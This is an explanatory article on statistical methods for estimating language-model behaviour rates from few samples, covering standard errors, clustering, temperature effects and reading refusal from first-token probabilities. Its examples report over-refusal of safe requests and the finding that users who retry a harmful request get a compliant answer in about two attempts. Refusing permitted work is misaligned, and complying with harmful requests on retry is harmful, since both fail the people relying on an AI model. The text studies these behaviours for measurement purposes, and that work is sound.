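# Estimating behavioural differences in language models from few samples: Monte Carlo and resampling methods

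## What a measured behaviour rate is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole conversation, it produces an answer, and it may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Whether a model "refuses safe requests" therefore rarely has a yes-or-no answer. An evaluator can instead ask for a behaviour rate, which is the probability that a model's answer shows a given behaviour, averaged over a stated set or distribution of prompts. The behaviour can be anything an observer can recognise in the answer, such as an invented citation or a refusal.

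Computing such a rate exactly is infeasible because it would mean summing probabilities over every answer the model could write, so evaluators estimate it. They sample some answers, label each one and take the share that shows the behaviour. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses an average over random samples to approximate a quantity that is too hard to compute exactly.

Developers publish these rates and use them to compare models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had very low rates of over-refusal (declining requests that are safe to answer, also called false refusal) on several safety topics. A month later, it placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates.

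### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each new token, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i. Software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z_i/T), draws one token at random from them, and adds it to the text. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the likelier one is drawn 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. By convention, temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. An early draw can settle the whole answer, since text that opens with "I'm sorry" tends to continue differently from text that opens with "Sure".

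Greedy decoding should make answers repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers vary because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service, changes the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting tiny difference can change which one the model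 picks. Once the engineers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) calls the random drawing of tokens intentional non-determinism and this variation unintentional non-determinism.

How much drift remains at temperature 0 depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24 percent of exact repeats gave a distinct output for gpt-4o-mini and about 9 percent for llama3.1-8b. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the drift has little effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The wording of an answer can change without the behaviour changing. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random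 draw) at each of four temperatures, and labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, between 5 and 12 percent of prompts got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 24 percent at temperature 1.0. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the labelling, not the model.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise, but it isn't always possible. Some reasoning models in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, do not accept temperature 0, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. Setting it to 0 also changes what is being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a one-word true/false test on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly from one third to one across the questions.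 Its average score is 2/3. At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below, so the average rises to 3/4.

Real models' behaviour rates also change with temperature, and not always in the same direction. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found safety failures in about 5.5 percent of answers at temperature 0 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. In Larsen's data, the models complied with harmful requests least often at 1.0, perhaps because their answers had become less coherent. A rate measured at temperature 0 may therefore not hold for a product that runs at a different temperature.

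### From one prompt to a percentage

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure model A's false refusal rate. The evaluator sends the model a safe request that sounds alarming, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", with the settings the product will use. A judge, which is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour, labels the answer 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The evaluator repeats this with 99 more safe prompts. If 12 of the 100 labels are 1, their average is 12/100, and the evaluator reports a rate of 12 percent.

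That number depends on two decisions. One is what counts as the model's answer. Claude Fable 5.2 runs behind safety classifiers, and when they decline a request, the developer receives a "refusal" code and can have another Claude model answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, one including the substitute's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

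The other decision is what counts as a refusal. Larsen's judge had a middle category, partial compliance, for answers that give limited help with warnings. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge classified 83.1 percent of the answers to harmful requests as refusal, 10.9 percent as partial compliance and 5.9 percent as compliance. The refusal rate is therefore 83 percent or 94 percent, depending on whether partial compliance counts as refusal.

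### Three quantities with one name

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. "Refusal rate" can refer to three of them.

The per-prompt probability is the probability that the model refuses one fixed prompt, across repeated samples of its answer. Broadwater models each answer as an independent yes-or-no trial whose probability depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. This is the right quantity to estimate when a user can repeat a request. If a model complies with a harmful request 10 percent of the time, a user who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one compliant answer. Among the 454 model-prompt pairs for which Larsen found any compliance, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was 2.

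The benchmark rate is the average of the per-prompt probabilities over a fixed list of prompts. If a model refuses three prompts with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.5, its benchmark rate on that list is 0.2. Because the prompts are fixed, the only randomness is in the answers. A developer who runs the same test suite before every release to check for changes on those prompts wants to estimate this rate.

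The population rate is the average over all the prompts that the list represents. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the actual questions as one draw from a "question universe" and argues that the average over this universe is the quantity of interest. Anyone who wants to know how a model will treat requests not on the list needs the population rate.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the last two for test scores and calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The choice between them can change a conclusion, since two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this can happen because the estimate of generalized accuracy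 also includes uncertainty from the selection of questions.

The weak point of the population rate is its population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Most evaluations use prompts that somebody wrote or picked from older collections, not a random sample from this population. Larsen's 876 prompts are plain harmful requests from two public sets, and he warns that disguised requests may give different results. A population rate estimated from such a list holds for similar prompts, and deciding which prompts are similar enough is a matter of judgement.

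### The estimate and its standard error

Draw n prompts at random from the population, collect one answer to each and write X₁ to Xₙ for the labels, each 0 or 1. The chance that a random prompt followed by a random answer gives a 1 is the population rate, p. The estimate is the average of the labels:

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Each label has expected value p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the average also has expected value p. In other words, plain sampling is unbiased, whether there are 3 answers or 3,000.

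The spread follows in three steps. A single label lies 1 − p above its mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent labels add, so the sum of n labels has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error:

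SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, evaluators put p̂ in its place. In percentage points the formula gives:

| True rate | 25 answers | 100 answers | 400 answers | 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Each column has four times as many answers as the one before it and half the error. One more decimal digit of precision requires a hundred times as many answers. In the top row, the error with 25 answers is larger than the rate itself.

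Testing each prompt only a few times makes the estimate for that prompt unreliable, but it does not bias the average over many prompts. If a model fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time, three answers will show no failure in 86 percent of tests, so Broadwater's warning that shallow testing substantially underestimates risk is usually right for a single prompt. In the other 14 percent of tests, the estimate is a third or more, and across many prompts the two kinds of error cancel. Larsen found that one answer to a prompt matched the majority label of all 20 answers only 92.5 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. That is a good reason not to classify individual prompts as safe or unsafe from one answer each, but it does not show that the average over 876 prompts is biased in either direction.

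The formula needs independent labels, and it fits the three estimands differently. For a per-prompt probability, n is the number of answers to that prompt. For a population rate, n is the number of prompts, with one answer each, because several answers to one prompt share that prompt's difficulty and carry less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. For a benchmark rate, the formula overstates the sampling error. If a model always treats a given prompt the same way, for example, running the list again would reproduce the score exactly, so the benchmark rate has no sampling error, although the population rate still has its full sampling error. According to NIST's summary, the usual calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide ranges for benchmark accuracy.

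A confidence interval is a range computed from the standard error so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value at a stated frequency, most often 95 percent. The usual method, which Miller recommends, gives a range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The 95 percent applies to the method over many studies, and the evaluator cannot tell whether any one interval contains the true value.

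Coverage is how often a type of interval contains the true value. A statistician can check it by choosing a true rate, simulating thousands of studies and counting how many of their intervals contain that rate. A method for making 95 percent intervals has poor coverage if only 85 percent of them contain the true value. Intervals built from the estimated standard error rely on averages of many labels following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. If none of 20 answers is a refusal, for example, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval has no width.

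### Twelve refusals against twenty

Suppose a second model, B, answers the same 100 safe prompts once each. Model A refuses 12 and model B refuses 20. Does B refuse safe requests more often than A?

The results table shows a gap of eight points. Whether the gap would survive a second run on the same prompts depends on the benchmark rates, while whether it would survive a new set of 100 prompts depends on the population rates. The two totals also don't show how many of the 12 prompts that A refused are among the 20 that B refused, though the evaluator knows this.

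Collecting many more answers would settle most of this, and it is often affordable for short questions with automatic labels. It costs more for agents, models that work through a task in many steps and reread their history as they go. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens reread from a cache. A run that takes in 500,000 new tokens, rereads 10 million and writes 100,000 would cost $10, so a hundred runs would cost $1,000. Cutting the standard error to a quarter takes 16 times as many runs, which would cost $16,000 for one model under one setting.

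Labelling answers can take more work than generating them. Broadwater cut the prompt set to about 225, five per risk category, citing computing and annotation limits. Broadwater still planned 100, 50 or 20 answers per prompt, depending on the temperature, which makes about 38,000 answers per model. A person who took a minute to label each answer would need about 640 hours.

Sometimes only a few prompts are available. HumanEval, a widely used test of Python coding, has 164 questions, so the score of a model that solves 80 percent of them has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Specialised topics have even fewer prompts. By Larsen's count, 30 of the 876 harmful requests concern misinformation and 15 concern self-harm.

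Large totals can also hide small samples. Larsen collected 70,080 answers across four models, four temperatures and 876 prompts, which is five answers per prompt for each model at each temperature.

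## More prompts or more answers per prompt

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 answers can send a model 1,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts five times each. The two plans cost about the same, but the second can have twice the error of the first. An average of labels, such as a refusal rate, varies for two reasons. Another sample of prompts would contain more or fewer that the model refuses, and the model might answer the same prompts differently on another run. Repeating prompts reduces only the second kind of variation.

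### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the per-prompt probability for prompt i. The between-prompt variance, B, is the variance of pᵢ across the population of prompts. The within-prompt variance, W, is the average over that population of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single label for prompt i.

Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random and collects K answers to each. The average label for one prompt misses the population rate p partly because pᵢ differs from p, which contributes B, and partly because K answers are a small sample of what the model does with that prompt, which contributes W/K. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n independent prompts divides the sum by n:

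variance of p̂ = (B + W/K) / n

Miller applied this split to language model evaluations in 2024. With K = 1, the split gives the usual variance p(1 − p)/n, because B is the average of pᵢ² minus p² and W is p minus the average of pᵢ², so they sum to p − p².

If the total number of answers is fixed at N = nK, substituting N/K for n in the formula gives (K·B + W)/N, which grows with K. So when a new prompt takes no more effort than another answer to an old one, one answer per prompt is at least as good as any other plan for estimating a population rate.

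Suppose a model never refuses 80 percent of the prompts in a population, always refuses 10 percent, and refuses the other 10 percent half the time. Its refusal rate is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The average of pᵢ² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.125, so B = 0.125 − 0.15² = 0.1025. Only the answers to the last group vary, so W = 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of √(0.1275/1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. Five answers to each of 200 prompts have a standard error of √((0.1025 + 0.005)/200), or 2.3 points. Matching the first plan with five answers per prompt would take 843 prompts, or 4,215 answers.

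### What a repeated answer is worth

The design effect is the variance of a clustered sample divided by the variance of the same number of independent answers:

design effect = [(B + W/K)/n] ÷ [(B + W)/(nK)] = (K·B + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

Here ρ = B/(B + W) is the correlation between two answers to the same randomly drawn prompt. If ρ is 0, a repeat is worth as much as a new prompt. If ρ is 1, a repeat is worth nothing. In the example ρ is 0.80, which gives these results for 1,000 answers:

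| Plan | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts × 1 answer | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 500 prompts × 2 answers | 1.8 | 554 | 1.5 |
| 200 prompts × 5 answers | 4.2 | 237 | 2.3 |
| 100 prompts × 10 answers | 8.2 | 121 | 3.2 |

An evaluator who treats all 1,000 answers as independent will report a standard error of 1.1 points for every row. With 200 prompts, a 95 percent confidence interval based on that figure would contain the true rate only about 66 percent of the time.

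The remedy is to average the labels within each prompt first, then compute the standard error from the n prompt averages. Their spread already includes both B and W/K, so the evaluator doesn't need to know either. Miller also gives a general formula, the clustered standard error, for groups of any size. If s stands for a single score, s̄ for the overall average and n now for the total number of scores, then:

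SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster

When scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Different prompts can form a cluster too, if they share a source. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Using Anthropic models' scores, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points without correcting for clustering and 1.34 with the correction. That is a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into ten languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. Refusal prompts made by filling in templates, or by rewording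 one request several ways, need the same check.

### When repeats pay

A good prompt can cost far more than an answer, since somebody has to write it and check that it is safe to answer. If a prompt costs as much as c answers, a budget worth C answers buys C/(c + K) prompts with K answers each, and the variance is smallest at K = √(c·W/B). In the example, this is 1.6 answers per prompt when c is 10 and 4.9 when c is 100. The gain from extra answers is small even when c is 100. With a budget worth 10,000 answers, the standard error is 3.4 points with five answers per prompt and 3.6 with one.

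When no more prompts are available, Miller advises raising K until W/K is much smaller than B. With 100 prompts from the example population, the standard error for the population rate is 3.6 points with one answer each and 3.3 with five, and more answers can never bring it below √(B/100), which is 3.2. Repeats help more in Miller's own illustration, where the per-prompt probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. There B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so two answers per prompt instead of one remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and more answers can never remove more than two thirds. For a model that treats most prompts consistently, as in the refusal example, the limit is only 20 percent.

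When the evaluator wants the benchmark rate and has used every prompt on the list, the choice of prompts adds no randomness, so B drops out and the variance is W/(nK). If the evaluator instead draws M of the list's N₀ items at random, the between-item term is multiplied by 1 − M/N₀, according to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers. Suppose the example population is now a fixed list of 200 prompts and the evaluator collects 200 answers. Asking each prompt once gives a standard error of 1.1 points, while asking 40 of them five times each gives 4.7. It is therefore still better to cover the list before repeating any prompts. After that, only repeats can reduce the error further, and five answers to every prompt bring it down to 0.5 points. As an estimate of the population rate, the same 1,000 answers still have an error of 2.3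 points.

W can't be estimated from one answer per prompt. Model A refused 12 of 100 safe prompts. It may always refuse those 12 and never the others, in which case a rerun would again give 12, or it may refuse every prompt 12 percent of the time, in which case reruns would vary with a standard error of 3.2 points. The 100 labels look the same in both cases. The standard error for the population rate is 3.2 points either way, but for the benchmark rate it could be anything from 0 to 3.2. A second answer to each prompt, or to a random subset, makes it possible to estimate W. Two answers to prompt i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is about half the share of prompts whose two answers disagree.

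Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, built a sampling plan on this idea. They took 880 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with five recorded pass-or-fail outcomes per task for each of 16 model configurations. For each configuration, they estimated the average of all 4,400 outcomes from 1,100 of them. Their plan sampled one random outcome from every task and a second from 220 random tasks, then used the number of disagreeing pairs to set the width of the confidence interval. The comparison method drew 1,100 of the 4,400 outcomes at random, which misses about a quarter of the tasks. The plan's squared error was 87 percent lower at the median, and its intervals were narrower in 15 of the 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6 percent. The repeats accounted for much of the narrowing, since intervals computed from the same data without the disagreement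 count were more than twice as wide.

The method needs a fairly long list of tasks. In simulated benchmarks where every task had a consistent outcome and the evaluator repeated about 10 percent of the tasks, its intervals were 31 percent wider than the comparison method's with 128 tasks and 34 percent narrower with 512. On recorded agent runs, its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. An evaluator with 100 prompts would probably gain little from it.

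### Classifying a prompt is a different task

Larsen's advice to ask every prompt at least three times seems to contradict all this. Larsen's study of harmful requests collected 20 answers per prompt from each model, spread over four temperatures, and used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The 20 answers did not all get the same label for 18.4 percent of prompts with Gemma 3 12B, and for between 26 and 28 percent with each of the other three models. Requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were among the least stable. One of them got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones.

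To find out how many answers per prompt are enough, Larsen took random subsets of the 20 answers to each prompt and compared each subset's majority label with the majority label of all 20. Agreement rose from about 92 percent with one answer to 95.0 percent with three, 96.3 percent with five and 97.8 percent with ten. The recommendation of three answers is based on agreement reaching 95 percent at that number.

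Those figures concern whether the model usually refuses a given prompt. A developer needs repeats to list the prompts that get past a model's safety training, but not to estimate an average over many prompts. With 600 answers from the example population, 600 prompts asked once give a standard error of 1.5 points, and 200 prompts asked three times give 2.4. Averaging each prompt's majority label would be worse still, because it adds a bias. If a model refuses a prompt 10 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is a refusal only 2.8 percent of the time.

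The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because the reference label comes from the same 20 answers as the sample being checked. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, one answer will match the majority of the 20 answers it belongs to about 59 percent of the time, but the majority of 20 fresh answers only 50 percent of the time. The 20 answers also come from four temperatures, so their majority may not be the model's usual behaviour at any one of them.

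### Items, wordings and repeats

An evaluation prompt usually wraps a question in instructions, and those instructions can take many forms. Every question shares the wording, so adding questions does not average its effect away. With V wordings, the variance of the average gains a term equal to the wording variance divided by V, whatever the number of questions. (Choosing among many combinations of such settings is a subject of its own.)

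Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three ways of spending a budget of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first used one wording and asked each question three times. The second used one wording and asked each question once, so it covered more questions. The third used a small pilot study to estimate each source of variance, then used the remaining calls to reduce the error most, which meant adding questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out. Asking three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-guided plan at every budget. Asking once did well until the questions ran out, but its error then stopped falling and at large budgets was about twice that of the pilot-guided plan. Accuracy varied little across the four wordings, from 83.9 to 85.3 percent.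 On a task more sensitive to wording, new wordings would be worth adding earlier.

Messing ran the same analysis on 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that repeated calls contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance of the average. The choice of judge model contributed the most. Using three wordings and three judges with no repeats cut the standard error by 49 percent and took nine times as many calls as the simplest design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 percent and took 120 times as many calls as the simplest design. The repeats were repeated judgements of the same answers, so the result does not measure how much the tested models themselves vary.

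Reruns can also make differences between models look more certain than they are. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, publishes intervals that include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that runs the agent), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

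Agents add levels to the formula. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) studies systems that search for documents and answer from what they find. It splits a fixed token budget among Q questions, T runs per question and R readings of the evidence collected in each run. If the three levels contribute variances B, W₁ and W₂, the variance of the average is (B + W₁/T + W₂/(T·R))/Q, so only increasing Q reduces all three terms.

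### Why a lower temperature is no shortcut

Setting the temperature to 0 nearly eliminates W without repeated answers, but only by changing the per-prompt probabilities. In the example, greedy decoding would make the model always refuse or always answer each prompt that it now refuses half the time. W would fall to 0, and the refusal rate would be somewhere between 10 and 20 percent instead of 15.

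Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily remove the variance either. In a version of Miller's true/false test where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, it raises B from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance stays the same with one answer per question, since B + W was already 1/4, but roughly triples with many.

Greedy decoding may also distort refusal rates, because it picks the most likely next token, which need not belong to the more likely kind of answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Of its refusals, 99.5 percent began with the token "I". Its other answers began in many ways, most often with "The" (31 percent) or "To" (28 percent). If the openings split in the same proportions on a prompt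 that the model refuses 35 percent of the time, "I" would have a probability of about 0.35 and "The" about 0.2, so greedy decoding would start with "I" and very probably refuse every time.

Measurements partly fit this picture. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts with greedy decoding, then drew ten answers per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. With greedy decoding, Qwen3.8-27B refused 964 of the 2,000 prompts in one of the three collections. On average, 94.5 percent of those refusals remained at temperature 1.0 and 84.0 percent at 2.0, a loss of 2.6 and 7.7 points of refusal rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, on the same collection, 98.5 and 92.1 percent remained. These losses are not the net change in the rate, because Howard and colleagues did not count prompts that a model answers with greedy decoding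 but sometimes refuses when sampled. Garbled text at high temperatures also accounts for some of the losses. The net effect can be the opposite, as in Larsen's data, where compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0.

### Reading the probability instead of sampling

Some models' software reports the probability of each possible next token. When one token settles the answer, as on a true/false test, the evaluator can read pᵢ directly instead of sampling. Miller recommends this wherever possible because it removes W at the temperature the evaluator cares about. For a population rate, this helps as much as unlimited repeats would, lowering the standard error from 3.6 points to 3.2 in the example with 100 prompts. For a benchmark rate, it eliminates the sampling error.

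A refusal is usually a whole sentence, so evaluators use its opening as a proxy. In the data of Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused in 3,713 of 36,680 answers, or 10.1 percent. The token "I" opened 99.5 percent of the refusals but also 1.7 percent of the other answers, so 11.6 percent of all answers began with it. Qwen3-8B refused 1.3 percent of the time, while counting answers that open with "I" or "As" would give 2.0 percent. A bias of about one percentage point is small compared with the standard error from 100 prompts, but it does not shrink as prompts are added. It also differs between models, so part of it remains in any comparison of the two. The true bias may well be larger, since the labels came from a search for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently.

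Longer openings are more specific but miss more cases. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal by the probability that Llama-3.2-3B starts its answer with "I can't". Among 11,000 answers labelled by a language model and human reviewers, about 88 percent of refusals began with that phrase. The probability was mediocre at ranking prompts, with an AUROC of 0.764, so a prompt the model refused scored higher than one it answered about 76 percent of the time.

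*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing false refusals, adds up the probabilities of a whole list of openings. The probability of each opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(refuse | x) = Σ over openings y of Π over tokens t of P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

The sum counts some text twice if one opening on the list is the start of another. It can also count a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question as a refusal, because "No," is on the list. Even careful lists miss some refusals. Howard and colleagues assembled refusal openings separately for each model, but their method still failed to recognise some greedy refusals by the opening, from 2.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 20 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of these missed refusals opened by deflecting the request, pushing back or refusing in unlisted words,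 and only 4.3 percent began as if complying and declined later.

An evaluator can avoid lists of phrases by forcing the model to answer in one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but this changes the behaviour. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most open-ended attempts and presented them with four options. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut the probability of the opening "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. A refusal rate measured in that format would be close to zero for a model that often refuses the same questions in conversation.

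A model may not follow such an instruction. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability against the option in the model's full answer. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and in 13 percent for the 70B version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, because the method picks the most likely letter even when the model is about to decline. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B scored 34.9 percent by first token and 41.0 percent by written answer. These are old models, and the larger ones did better, but the check is easy to repeat on a new model with a few hundred full answers.

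Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, fed the probabilities of every possible first token to a simple classifier, which sorted chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary requests with over 99 percent accuracy for small open models. Accuracy was 97 to 98 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which only the 20 most likely tokens are available. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled each chat by its kind of prompt, counting harmful requests as refusals, so the test measured how well the first token separates kinds of prompt. It left out borderline prompts that a model refuses only some of the time, where an evaluator most needs a probability. Reasoning models begin with a hidden train of thought, so they inserted an empty thinking passage and read the next token. The resulting probability describes the model when it answers without thinking, and its refusal rate after thinking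 may be different.

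## Sampling from many combinations of prompt settings

How often a model refuses depends on how the prompt is phrased as well as on what it asks for. An evaluator who wants to know which features of a prompt matter has to vary several of them, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how false refusal changes when a prompt mentions a persona, meaning a type of person such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person". Their 15 personas and nine wordings of the instruction gave 135 versions of every text.

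Their prompts ask how a person matching the persona would label a text, rather than telling the model to play the persona. The nine wordings combine three phrasings of that question with three response formats. One format leaves the answer unrestricted, one adds an instruction to reply only with the label, and the third also requires the model to pick one of the options.

### Ten random pairs per text

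Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew ten random pairs of persona and wording for each text instead of running all 135 versions. They inserted the text and the persona into the wording to make ten inputs, then sent every input to every model. They call this nested Monte Carlo sampling because they select the texts and then draw random pairs for each one.

The persona is drawn independently of the wording, so the average of all answers with the Muslim persona is an unbiased estimate of that persona's refusal rate averaged over the nine wordings, even though no text appears in all nine. Varying one setting at a time would take only 23 versions per text (15 personas with a default wording, plus the other eight wordings with a default persona), but it would compare personas only under the default wording and wordings only under the default persona.

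One of the three tasks, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), had 3,000 texts. The full grid for this task would have had 405,000 inputs, and the random draw had 30,000. Across all three tasks, the random draw had 127,010 inputs instead of about 1.7 million. With 16 models, this required two million answers instead of 27 million.

Sampling combinations leaves less data on interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. On the inference task, each persona has about 2,000 answers per model, but each of the 135 persona-wording pairs has only about 222, against 3,000 in the full grid. At a refusal rate of 10 percent, the standard error for one pair is 2.0 percentage points instead of 0.5. Two given personas appear with the same wording on the same text in only about 4.4 percent of texts, or roughly 130 of the 3,000. The data also cannot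 show how a persona changes the answer to a particular text, since most texts have no answer for most pairs.

An evaluator who uses this design at temperature 0 should draw the ten pairs without replacement. If the draws are independent, about 29 percent of texts get the same pair twice, and under greedy decoding the repeat adds almost no information.

### What the study found

The 16 models were open-weight versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 1 to 32 billion parameters, small by current standards. The other two tasks were rating how polite a text is and how offensive it is. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a listed phrase such as "I cannot", so answers opening with a plain "No," also counted.

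Averaged over models, the refusal rate was 1.37 percent for inference, 5.64 percent for politeness and 14.68 percent for offensiveness. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between tasks. On offensiveness, they ranged from 0 percent for Qwen2.5-32B to 87.36 percent for Llama2-13B. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but newer Gemma models refused more. Gemma-7B refused 0.19 percent of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma2-9B refused 13.18 percent.

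The response format mattered a great deal for some models, and in opposite directions. These are refusal rates on the offensiveness task, in percent:

| Model | All formats | Free answer | Label only | Must pick one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.4 | 74.3 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.5 | 54.6 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.2 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

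Asking for a bare label nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B but made Llama2-13B refuse more. This interaction is detectable because each format has a third of the data. A study with a single wording would have ranked these models differently depending on the wording.

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over models and over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, they were highest for the Black and White personas and lowest for the able-bodied person and the man. For the offensiveness task, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ran prompts without a persona. Adding one raised the refusal rate by 12.38 points for Llama2-13B, 14.08 for Llama3-8B, 13.15 for Gemma2-9B and 17.27 for Qwen1.5-32B, which refused nothing without a persona.

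The researchers computed a sensitivity index for each of the four factors to compare them on one scale. The choice of model had the highest index, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

### The sensitivity index for a yes/no outcome

The index uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Let p be the overall refusal rate and p_x the rate at one setting x, such as one persona. Refusal is a yes/no outcome, so the overall distribution puts probability p at 1 and 1 − p at 0. Turning it into the distribution at setting x requires moving probability |p − p_x| from one point to the other. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is this probability times the squared distance it moves. The points are 1 apart, so the result is |p − p_x|.

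The index averages this cost over the settings, weighting each by how often it occurs, and divides by the largest value the average can take. If the factor fully determined the outcome, p_x would be 1 on a share p of the answers and 0 on the rest. The average cost would then be p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). Hence:

index = mean of |p − p_x| ÷ 2p(1 − p)

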